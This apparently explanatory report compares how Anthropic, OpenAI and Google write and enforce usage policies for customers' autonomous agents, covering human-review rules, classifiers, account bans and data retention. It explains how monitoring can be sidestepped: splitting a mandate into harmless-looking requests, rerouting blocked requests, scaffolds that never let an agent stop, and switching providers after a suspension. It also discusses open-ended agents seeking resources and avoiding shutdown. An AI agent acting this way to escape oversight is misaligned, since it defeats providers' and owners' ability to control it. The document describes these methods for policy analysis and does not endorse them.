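# Usage policies for autonomous AI agents and how they have been enforced against API customers

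## How a customer's agent comes under a usage policy

Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are companies that run large AI models on computers they control and sell access to the models. Most people use these models in a chat window, but firms and programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers. An API customer is a person or firm that uses a model this way under a contract with the provider or a reseller. The contract includes a usage policy, which lists the uses the provider forbids and the precautions it requires.

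An agent is a model with tools that let it act over a long series of steps, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. When a model only writes text, someone has to read the text and act on it before much can go wrong, but an agent takes many of its steps without that person. The customer writes the software around the model, called the scaffold, which holds the goal, memory and tools and decides when to call the model again. The standing goal that the customer gives the agent is called its mandate.

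The people who build an agent decide how closely it is supervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without its user's involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only call a calculator is still highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

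### One request, there and back

Suppose a small firm sells phone cases online and wants an agent to manage the shop. Its programmer gives the agent tools to read the sales figures, change a price, buy advertising and email a supplier. The agent is told to raise the shop's monthly profit to $5,000 within a $500 budget, then report back.

The scaffold starts by sending a request to the provider's model. The request contains a system prompt, where the customer puts standing instructions and usually the mandate, along with a description of each tool and a message telling the model to begin. The model can't look up the sales figures itself. As Anthropic puts it in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." It returns a structured note that names the sales tool and gives "November" as the month. The scaffold runs that query on the firm's own database and sends a second request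 with the figures attached. The model then requests a cut in the price of one case to $11. The scaffold makes the change and sends back the result. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer, hits a length limit or declines to go on. The programmer can set the scaffold to repeat the whole process, for example every morning for a year.

The interface is stateless by default, as Anthropic explains in *Using the Messages API*, so the customer sends the full conversation with every request. By the fortieth step, the shop's request contains the system prompt and dozens of tool calls with their results. The provider does not always store this information after answering, because some customers have zero data retention, which means that their prompts and outputs are not kept.

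The provider still can't see much of what happens on the customer's side. The model receives a tool's description and whatever result the customer returns, but not the tool's code. The history is the customer's version of events, because Anthropic lets customers write the model's earlier turns. The mandate reaches the provider only if the scaffold puts it in a request. The programmer could keep the profit goal in the scaffold and send the model only small jobs that would each look like ordinary copywriting, such as writing an advertisement for a blue phone case.

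In some arrangements, the provider does more of the work. Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches, up to a cap, before the customer gets a response. It also sells Claude Managed Agents, a ready-made scaffold on managed infrastructure, and is testing a feature that briefly stores a conversation between requests. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic still goes to tools that customers define and run themselves.

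Human review, in which a person with authority to change the outcome checks an agent's decision or action before it takes effect, fits naturally after the model outputs a tool call and before the scaffold runs it. The shop's programmer might let price changes through at once but hold every email to a supplier until the owner has read it. When the tools run on the shop's own machine, the API does not force the owner to do this, so a provider that wants review has to require it in the contract.

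### Who has agreed to what

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using its apps, developers on the API, customers who come through a cloud company or an authorized reseller, and the end users of whatever those customers build. A shopper who chats with the phone-case agent has probably never read the policy, so in practice the provider relies on the shop to apply it to the shopper. Under the May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement, customers promised not to break OpenAI's policies or let their end users break them. They were also responsible for everything that happened under their accounts, including what end users did through their applications. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, shows a later version in effect from January 1, 2026.

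Under terms like these, if a shopper talks the shop's agent into writing a phishing email, the violation lands on the shop's account.

Many firms get their models through a cloud company they already pay, and the model developer's usage policy can still apply to them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and Bedrock customers who use Claude accept Anthropic's commercial terms, in a version dated August 18, 2025. Those terms include the usage policy and require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including checks on who they are and how they use the model.

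AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service, and the additional terms are the models' public licences. So a firm that switches its shop agent from Claude to Qwen can stay on Amazon's cloud without being bound by Anthropic's policy, though AWS's own service terms still apply. Resellers can also pass on a provider's terms. Carahsoft, which sells technology to US government agencies, supplies Anthropic's terms with a link to the usage policy.

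Intermediaries are services that pass other people's requests on to a provider's model. Some are authorized resellers, but others resell or proxy access to Claude without authorization, which Anthropic forbids. Customers of an unauthorized service may have no agreement with Anthropic, and those customers' requests arrive under another account's name. The same part of the policy forbids distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, without Anthropic's approval.

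Both companies hold the customer responsible for the agent's actions. Anthropic requires users to make sure that the agents they build or deploy comply, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems." OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, similarly make customers responsible for the actions that follow from the access, authority and instructions they choose to give an agent. Customers must also provide oversight that fits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI wrote that clause for "dots and related agentic features", and it doesn't mention agents that customers build for themselves on the API. Those fall more clearly under the general rule that customers are responsible for their accounts. On a plain reading, both companies' terms hold customers responsible even for actions the agent chose by itself.

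Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer had to cover OpenAI against third-party claims over the customer's application, or over use that broke the agreement. The usual liability cap of twelve months of payments did not apply to that obligation. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock are similar for claims over use that breaks the usage policy. These terms only allocate liability between provider and customer. A supplier whom the shop's agent defrauds has signed neither contract and would have to rely on ordinary law.

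### From a blocked answer to a closed account

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Throttling reduces how fast an account can make requests, and a limit might remove one model or feature. Suspension cuts off access but can be reversed, while termination ends the user's relationship with Anthropic.

Providers run safety classifiers, automated detectors that score requests and outputs for signs of forbidden use, and a classifier can block a single response without anyone having looked at the account. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer then receives a technically successful response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Harmless security work can trigger the cyber category, and useful life-science work can trigger the biology one. The customer can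 often get an answer by resending the request to a different Claude model, and a setting makes the API do this automatically for some categories. Anthropic also states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. When the phone-case agent has an answer blocked, its scaffold tries another model or drops that task and moves on to the next.

Acting against an account also stops the next task. This may follow an account review, in which the provider's staff investigate the account's activity, but it can also be automated. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, written for GPT-5 and currently aimed at biological and chemical risks, describes the steps unusually explicitly. If a customer's organization repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access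 to the model.

A business with many end users can avoid some of this by attaching a stable code to each of them. OpenAI may then delay a suspicious user's response while it runs more checks, or block only that user's code if it is highly confident of a violation. It currently has no way to unblock an individual code. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the one user if the customer sends these codes, or for the whole organization if the customer doesn't. An agent that works only for its owner has no separate end user to single out, so the owner's access is at risk.

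The contracts give providers more discretion than these ladders suggest. Under its Bedrock terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking the policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It may also end the contract on thirty days' notice without giving a reason. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension, but could skip the notice where necessary. Before terminating for a breach, it had to give the customer thirty days to fix the problem. Suspension is therefore the quicker remedy. It stops an agent that depends on that provider's model, but leaves the scaffold in place, with its tools, passwords and money.

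Outsiders see little of this. The same OpenAI agreement barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Cases tend to become public when a banned customer complains, or when a provider publishes a threat report, its own account of misuse it found and stopped.

### Agents with no finish line

The phone-case agent's job is finished when monthly profit reaches $5,000 and it reports, and it may not spend more than $500 getting there. If its mandate were instead "make as much money as you can and reinvest it", no amount of profit would finish the job, and every dollar earned would go towards earning more. It would then be an open-ended maximizing agent, which is an agent told to get as much of something as possible, with no target at which it stops and no limit on its methods beyond the law or a short list of bans.

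People worry about such agents because gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help them do the job. Say the agent starts with $500 and earns 10% a month on everything it holds. After *n* months it has 500 × 1.1ⁿ dollars, which is about $1,570 after one year, $4,900 after two and $15,500 after three. Doubling the starting money doubles each figure. A shutdown after the first year forfeits all later growth, and that loss is larger the further ahead the agent plans. So if the mandate is the only thing that counts, extra resources are always worth having and a shutdown is always a loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same few things, such as resources and their own continued operation, because those things are useful for almost any goal.

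The bounded mandate creates some of the same incentive, since an agent that goes offline at $4,000 a month has also failed. But the incentive ends at $5,000, and the budget prevents the agent from raising more money to get there faster. An agent could still behave badly within these bounds, for example by sending spam to hit a modest profit target.

Even if an action would serve the mandate, the model may well not take it. A model might respond to the open-ended instruction by setting up a few listings and then asking what to do next. Here the scaffold matters as much as the model. If the programmer has the scaffold answer every "finished" with "keep going", the agent keeps working when the model alone would have stopped.

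Many legitimate goals have no end point. An investment fund tries to earn the best return it can, and a shop owner may tell a manager to sell as many phone cases as possible. The limits mostly come from outside the instruction: someone approves the budget, the bank asks questions, and the manager goes home at the end of the day. The same is true of software. An agent told to maximize sales is not an open-ended maximizing agent in the sense above if its only tool moves prices between $8 and $15. An agent with exactly the same instruction in its system prompt is one if it has its own payment account, can rent servers and start new businesses, and runs in a scaffold that never lets it stop.

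## What the policies in force in late 2026 forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released its revision on October 8 with its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and its policy page lists November 12 as the effective date. OpenAI released its revised *Usage policies* (2026) on October 21, and they took effect on November 20. Google last changed its main list of forbidden uses in December 2024, though its terms of service now contain clauses on agents.

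All three lists mostly ban particular harms, such as fraud or hacking. Each company also wants a person involved in certain important decisions. The companies differ most over which decisions those are and what the person has to do.

### Anthropic's outright bans

Anthropic sorts its rules into three groups. The universal standards apply to every user and every use. The high-risk requirements apply to certain kinds of advice, decisions and machinery. A short set of additional guidelines covers chatbots, products for minors, agents and software listed in Anthropic's directories.

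The universal standards have fifteen headings, which cover subjects such as weapons, attacks on power grids, child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence and fraud. They apply equally to a person using a chat window and to an agent, but an agent makes some of the forbidden conduct much easier. Customers may not build automated tools for breaking into many systems at once, send spam, post fake reviews or run bots that claim to be human. They also may not use Claude to get around the terms of other platforms. Many websites forbid automated visitors in their terms, so a customer whose agent gets around such a rule could be in breach of Anthropic's policy even if no law forbids the visit.

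The 2026 text also has a new section on deceptive campaigns, which Anthropic had previously banned under separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The section covers both commercial and political deception, including the tools and infrastructure for it. One clause bans networks of websites that pose as independent sources to influence the answers people get from search engines and AI systems. A phone-case seller would break this rule if its agent set up five supposedly unaffiliated review sites that all praised the same case.

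Some of this conduct is allowed with the right permission. A customer may look for security holes in a system if its owner has authorized the work, and security professionals can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Other bans apply no matter how closely a person supervises the model. Customers may not use Claude to decide or even recommend whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge, or what sentence a court should impose. However, Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with some government customers.

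### When a qualified person has to look

Anthropic's high-risk requirements are based on what it calls a High-risk AI Recommendation, and it lists eleven areas where one can arise. The first three mostly concern advice: telling people what to do in a legal matter, diagnosing or treating a patient, and recommending particular investments or preparing someone's tax return. The other eight concern decisions about people in credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status, which includes immigration cases and arbitration. Employment, for example, covers screening job applicants, setting workers' shifts, and judging their performance.

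A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before the customer acts on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change it, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one for that work. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. The customer must clearly tell the person affected that AI played a part, but need not name Claude or Anthropic.

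Suppose an apartment rental company builds an agent on Claude to handle applications. The agent can answer questions about parking and pets without human review, as long as it tells people that it is an AI. It can also summarize each application for the staff. But if it ranks the applicants, a qualified person has to review the ranking before the company uses it, and the company has to tell the applicants about the AI. Once a manager has chosen a tenant, the agent can send the rejections by itself, because Anthropic exempts carrying out a decision a person has already made. It could also reject everyone whose income is less than three times the rent, if the company has fixed that rule in advance and the model exercises no judgment about the individual.

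Anthropic exempts "Business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual" from the requirements. This exemption covers most of what a commercial agent does. The agent can set prices, including the rent on an empty apartment, buy advertising, order stock, rent servers and negotiate with other companies. No human has to review these decisions before they take effect, however large they are. The universal bans still apply, so the agent can't lie to those companies or break into their systems.

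The finance area covers a "personalized recommendation" to buy or sell specific investments, which plainly includes advice an agent gives to clients. It is unclear whether it also covers an agent that trades its owner's own money, since such an agent may not be recommending anything to anyone.

Anthropic also waives the review, where the law allows, for four kinds of decision that go wholly in the individual's favour: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced payment doesn't count as wholly favourable. Loan and tenancy approvals aren't on the list, so they need a reviewer just as refusals do. That makes some sense for loans, since a loan that somebody can't repay harms them.

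### Machinery and software

The controls on physical equipment are new in 2026. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone. Anthropic lists six kinds of action:

- moving through space that people share, as a vehicle or drone does
- applying enough force to injure
- controlling hazardous energy or materials
- acting on the human body, for example by adjusting a drug dose
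- controlling safety systems such as alarms and locks
- running industrial processes where a fault could injure workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch such equipment and stop it at any time. It must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits such as those on speed and force. If a warehouse robot has a top speed of one metre per second, its own controller must enforce that limit so that no output from Claude can raise it. Household devices are exempt if they run within the manufacturer's limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Commands that a qualified person checks before the machine carries them out are also exempt.

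Anthropic requires a stop button for a robot arm but nothing comparable for a software agent, even one that controls a bank account and a hundred rented servers, unless the agent also does something on the high-risk list. The clause that makes customers responsible for their agents leaves the choice of safeguards to the customer.

The difference also matters when Anthropic suspends an account. A robot that follows the policy stops when the suspension cuts its connection. The policy doesn't require the same of a software agent, and the agent's scaffold can send its next request to another company's model.

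### How Anthropic's rules have moved since 2024

The version that Anthropic put into effect on June 6, 2024 had a shorter high-risk list, with seven entries: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published media content. A qualified professional had to review both advice to consumers or the public and decisions about individuals. The policy barely mentioned agents, requiring only that customers disclose that an outward-facing agent was an AI.

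The next major version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on September 15, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, and had a section of guidelines for agents. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic also published a help article with detailed examples of prohibited agentic use. But the company narrowed the review requirement at the same time. The wording preserved by ConductAtlas (2026) limits the high-risk requirements to "specific consumer-facing use cases".

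The 2026 policy removed that limit. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a High-risk AI Recommendation or to control dangerous equipment. For example, if an employer had Claude rank its own staff for dismissal, the 2024 text required a professional to review the decision because it concerned an individual. The 2025 wording seems to have exempted this use, since the employer was not serving a consumer. The 2026 text explicitly covers it, because the employment area includes disciplining and terminating workers.

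Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules. That is fair for the section on deceptive campaigns, but it understates the change for companies that use Claude on their own employees, because they now have to find a reviewer and tell the staff.

Anthropic loosened other rules over the same period. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic removed journalism from its high-risk list in November 2026. An agent can therefore write and publish news stories without an editor reviewing them, though the bans on disinformation still apply.

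The political rules changed even more. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned all use of its models to promote a candidate or lobby officials. Neowin reports that by September 2025 the company had replaced its blanket bans on political content with narrower bans on deception and disruption. In November 2026 it also dropped a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting, according to Rijo. A customer may now have an agent lobby for a bill, as long as the agent doesn't hide who is paying for the campaign or pretend to be human.

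In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might act if it learned that a customer had violated the policy, but now it needs only to suspect that a customer may have. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* also records that the October revision added warnings and limits to the list of penalties, which gave Anthropic milder options along with the lower threshold.

### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

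OpenAI's policy is shorter than Anthropic's and defines much less. Many of its bans are only a few words long, and some have no counterpart in Anthropic's policy. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for real-money gambling, political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI therefore forbids an agent that lobbies openly for a bill, which Anthropic allows.

The rule that matters most for agents forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review." OpenAI counts any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". It lists twelve areas:

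- critical infrastructure
- education
- housing
- employment
- financial activities and credit
- insurance
- legal matters
- medical matters
- essential government services
- safety components of products
- national security, intelligence and law enforcement
- migration

OpenAI introduces its list with "such as", so it could apply the rule in an area it hasn't named, whereas Anthropic's list of eleven is closed.

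Until November 2026, OpenAI's rule applied to decisions. A copy of its *Usage policies* printed on November 7, 2025 has "high-stakes decisions" where the current text has "high-stakes actions". The rule now names actions, decisions, transactions and submissions, in nearly the same areas as the older list that ConductAtlas preserved.

The new wording also covers agents that act without clearly making a decision themselves. If an agent files visa applications for a firm's clients, a wrong answer on a form can lose someone their visa. Under the old wording, the firm could have argued that the immigration authority makes the decision and the agent only sends in the form. The word "submissions" now covers this case. The new wording also applies to an agent that moves a customer's savings between accounts, where it may be hard to identify any single decision.

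OpenAI's rule covers more than Anthropic's here. In the earlier example, an apartment manager picks a tenant and leaves the agent to send the rejections. Anthropic explicitly exempts that step, but OpenAI doesn't, and a rejection affects a person's access to housing. The manager could argue that choosing the tenant was the human review, which seems reasonable, but OpenAI's policy doesn't confirm it.

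OpenAI also doesn't define "human review." Its rule doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular qualification or specify how careful the review has to be, so it is unclear whether a clerk who clicks "approve" on 400 rejections an hour would satisfy it. Anthropic requires a meaningful review by a qualified person, which gives it firmer grounds to object to that clerk, although it doesn't set a minimum time or sample either.

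OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells users of ChatGPT agent, a consumer product that can operate websites, not to automate stock trades or other investment transactions. OpenAI's general policy has no such blanket ban. A developer who builds a trading agent on the API therefore has to determine whether its trades materially affect a person and, if they do, put a human in the loop.

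OpenAI has also narrowed one rule. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the October 2025 version, quotes a ban on providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional. The 2026 text applies the ban to building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others, so it still covers a company that sells a legal-advice agent but no longer covers people who ask a model about their own lawsuit.

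### Approval for services that pass on access

The November text also requires anyone who runs a service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models to get OpenAI's review and approval first. An application doesn't need approval merely because it uses the models to power its own features, so the phone-case shop can use an OpenAI model for its customer chat without asking. A website that sells visitors a key to send whatever requests they like to the same model does need approval.

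OpenAI used to review customers' applications before launch, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them. It has since brought back advance approval for sellers of access, but ordinary customers can still launch an agent without showing it to OpenAI.

Some services fall between the two descriptions. On some platforms, each user writes a mandate for an agent and chooses a model from a menu, and the agent runs on the platform's servers. The platform would say that the model powers its product. OpenAI could answer that the users are in effect sending their own requests to its models through someone else's account. The wording supports either reading, and the choice between them matters because such a platform may host thousands of agents whose owners OpenAI has never dealt with.

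Anthropic's ban on unauthorized resale has much the same effect, since in both cases the intermediary needs permission.

### Google's supervision rule and its terms for agents

Google's general rule is the weakest of the three. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" if they are made without human supervision in high-risk domains, such as employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare.

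The rule covers only decisions with a detrimental effect, so an agent could accept tenants by itself and would need supervision only to reject them. Supervision is also looser than review. A manager who looks over a weekly report of rejected applicants is arguably supervising the agent, even though each rejection took effect days earlier. Google doesn't say whether that is enough. An earlier version, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, prohibited automated decisions in domains that affect people's rights or well-being. The later text is more permissive because it allows them under supervision.

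Google's product terms are much stricter on some subjects. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to use the API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Anthropic would allow a diagnosis that a doctor has reviewed, while Google's API terms forbid this even with a doctor's review. They also forbid customers to use Google's robotics models for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare and transportation. Anthropic permits some of that work if a person is ready to stop the machine.

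The same terms make the customer solely responsible for what Google's agentic services do, including Computer Use, which lets a model operate a computer. The customer decides whether the service suits the task and which systems it may access, and must exercise judgment and supervision in live use. The terms also restrict the scaffold: "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." If the service pauses before a purchase and requests approval, the customer's software may not approve it automatically. A scaffold that replies "keep going" to every message would break this rule the first time it received such a request. None of the three companies has a more specific rule about what a customer's scaffold may do while an agent is running. However, the rule applies only when the service requests confirmation, and the terms don't say when it must.

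Customers who buy through Google's cloud division have a separate contract. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* define AI agents as goal-oriented systems that perform tasks for the customer "in a supervised or autonomous manner". The terms incorporate the general list of prohibited uses and again make the customer responsible for the agent's actions and for supervising it in production.

In that contract, Google promises to cover customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over what its models generate, but it states that an agent's actions are not generated output. The promise may therefore help a customer whose agent writes an infringing product description, but the customer can't rely on it if the agent sells somebody else's photographs.

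Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid researchers from using suggestions from Co-Scientist, Google's multi-agent system for proposing scientific experiments, until they have reviewed, verified and meaningfully modified them. Google requires nothing this strict for an agent that runs a shop.

### Goals, money and running time

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, Google's list of prohibited uses and Google's Gemini API terms have no rule against an agent that copies itself to new servers or builds up money and computing power. They also set no maximum running time or spending limit, and they don't forbid open-ended goals as such. Writing "make as much money as you can, and never stop" into a system prompt would not by itself break any clause.

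The general bans cover some ways of pursuing the goal. An agent that copies itself onto someone else's server without permission has gained unauthorized access to a computer, which all three companies prohibit in one form or another. Anthropic's policy also forbids customers from paying for Claude with a stolen card or opening a new account to get around a ban. But none of the listed bans covers an agent that rents a server with money it earned honestly and installs a second copy of its scaffold there.

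There is a decent case for writing the policies this way. Anthropic says its policy focuses on how people use its products and doesn't rule out any industry or line of business as such. An ambitious goal harms nobody by itself, and a ban on open-ended mandates would be easy to dodge, since the customer could replace "as much as you can" with a target of a trillion dollars. The drawback is that permissible steps can add up to an alarming total, which no clause addresses. OpenAI does reserve the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, but customers can't tell from this in advance how much money or computing power would be too much.

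The table compares the main rules on human involvement and access.

| Provider and rule | What triggers it | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: advice and decisions | A recommendation about an individual in one of eleven areas | Meaningful review by a qualified person, and telling the individual that AI played a part | Business operations that don't concern a specific individual, fixed rules, carrying out a person's decision, four kinds of wholly favourable decision |
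| Anthropic: machinery | Hardware that acts without human approval and could injure someone | A qualified person who can stop it, a safe state if the connection fails, limits independent of the model | Software agents, low-risk household devices, commands that a qualified person checks first |
| OpenAI: high-stakes actions | An action, decision, transaction or submission that materially affects a person in a sensitive area | Human review | Who must review, and how carefully |
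| OpenAI: intermediaries | A service that gives third parties direct access to the models | OpenAI's prior review and approval | Applications that only use the models to power their own features |
| Google: automated decisions | A decision with a material detrimental impact on individual rights in a high-risk domain | Human supervision | Favourable decisions, and whether supervision must come before the decision takes effect |
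| Google: agentic services | Use of services such as Computer Use | The customer's own judgment and supervision in production, and no automatic bypassing of confirmation requests | When the service must ask for confirmation |

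## How violations are found and how often accounts are banned

Providers don't inspect most agents before launch, so they have to find violations in the traffic afterwards. Software scores each request as it arrives, and further checks look for patterns across an account. Outsiders sometimes report misuse. Staff may then investigate, and the provider can warn or ban the customer, who can appeal.

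### From one request to a pattern

The provider's system blocks an answer or flags it for later review only if a safety classifier's score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless work.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the classifier is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a million requests and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag 90 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags will be right, so a single flag is poor grounds for closing an account. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns API customers based on how much violating activity it finds across their whole account.

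Some misuse is visible only across several requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a slower version in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from an ordinary IT department.

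OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the agent-specific risk that an agent may carry on after its user has told it to stop. If the agent's next step is to send a routine email, a classifier that checks only the email won't flag it. Providers also look for separate accounts that one operator controls, mainly to catch people who copy models.

Classifiers can only catch violations in traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to those platforms. They weren't API customers, so the case doesn't show a flaw in API monitoring, but the classifiers were off for eleven months at a company that takes this risk very seriously.

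Providers can also study their traffic without having staff read it. In a privacy-preserving summary, a model labels each exchange and groups similar ones under a general description. To protect privacy, the system then drops any group that includes too few customers. Staff might learn that many agents monitor email and alert someone to urgent business messages, but they wouldn't see anyone's email. This method works well for noticing a new kind of use that is spreading, but poorly for finding one customer doing something nobody else does, because the system would drop that customer's group.

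### Tips from outside

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information, which would include press reports. Anyone who uses Claude can also report a safety problem by email. The company pays outside researchers who find weaknesses in its classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). It also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which AI developers share information about risks. In 2026 the forum announced plans to share this information with some non-member organizations.

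Tips matter more for agents than for chatbots because much of what an agent does happens on computers the provider can't see. If the phone-case agent cheats a supplier, the supplier has the emails and the unpaid invoice, while the provider may have only a few dozen polite messages. But the supplier probably doesn't know which company's model wrote the emails, and so doesn't know whom to tell.

### Review, ban and appeal

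Anthropic says that by default, no employee can read a customer's stored conversations with its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for a specific reason, such as when an automated system has flagged the content. A log they can't alter records each access.

Anthropic's investigators then work out what the user was doing and how, and try to identify who is behind the account if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. The company sometimes also tells governments, partner organizations or the public.

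Google similarly combines automated systems with human review. It notifies users of confirmed violations, and if violations are repeated, it may restrict their use of its generative AI or their Google account. A small firm that uses one account for both its email and its agent could therefore lose access to both.

A Claude user can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, which the Safeguards team reviews. If Anthropic has paused a whole organization over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review. Anthropic tells customers who think a warning was a mistake to send an email instead. It currently warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal.

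### What the providers store

A provider can look for patterns only in the data it has kept. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so a customer's record of suspected violations can outlast the conversations.

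OpenAI's *Your data* also sets a default of 30 days for keeping logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer zero data retention to customers they approve. Under this arrangement, Anthropic still keeps the classifier results and can store flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of its monitoring logs but keeps images that a scan has flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

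The classifiers still run on every request, so a customer with zero data retention can still have an answer blocked. Zero data retention mainly makes it harder to detect patterns across interactions. Until August 2026, OpenAI's safety systems checked each of these customers' interactions separately, which would miss the person in Houze's example.

Zero data retention doesn't cover some of the providers' own agent services. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, the company's ready-made scaffold, stay on its systems until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's agents service works in much the same way. Customers who build their own scaffold can therefore leave far less evidence with the provider than those who use the provider's.

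### Two answers for the strongest models

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as a normal option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2, which any customer can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is limited to approved partners. Anthropic requires prompts and outputs to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Customers can keep zero data retention for other Claude models and turn on storage for one workspace without changing the rest.

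The company expected to lose business over the change. In a risk report that Axios quotes, it called the change "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and worried that competitors would not do the same.

OpenAI took a different approach in August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps customer content either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI's staff see the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it. By November, the company's data terms included the system as an option for customers with zero data retention.

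Suppose each system flags a security firm that was testing a client's network with permission. An approved reviewer at Anthropic can read the conversation and may find the client's authorization in it. OpenAI's staff would see only a label such as "cyber" and a severity level, so the firm would have to produce the evidence itself. Private Safety Processing gives customers more privacy, but innocent customers must rely more on their own records.

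The two companies' data retention policies are becoming more similar. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, it offers some customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

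### When a cloud company holds the data

When customers use Claude through a cloud company, either that company or Anthropic processes their data, depending on the product. The cloud company processes it on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud. Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry.

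The 30-day rule for the strongest models applies on Bedrock too, but the stored data stays with AWS. Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic to these models. It doesn't explain in its help pages who would read the flagged records that AWS holds, and it refers customers to the cloud companies' documentation for storage details.

The arrangement makes it easier for a customer to split an agent's work between the two companies. If the phone-case agent sends its advertising jobs to Claude through Bedrock and its supplier emails straight to Anthropic, AWS stores the advertising jobs and Anthropic stores the emails, so neither has the whole conversation unless they combine their records.

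### What a million tool calls looked like

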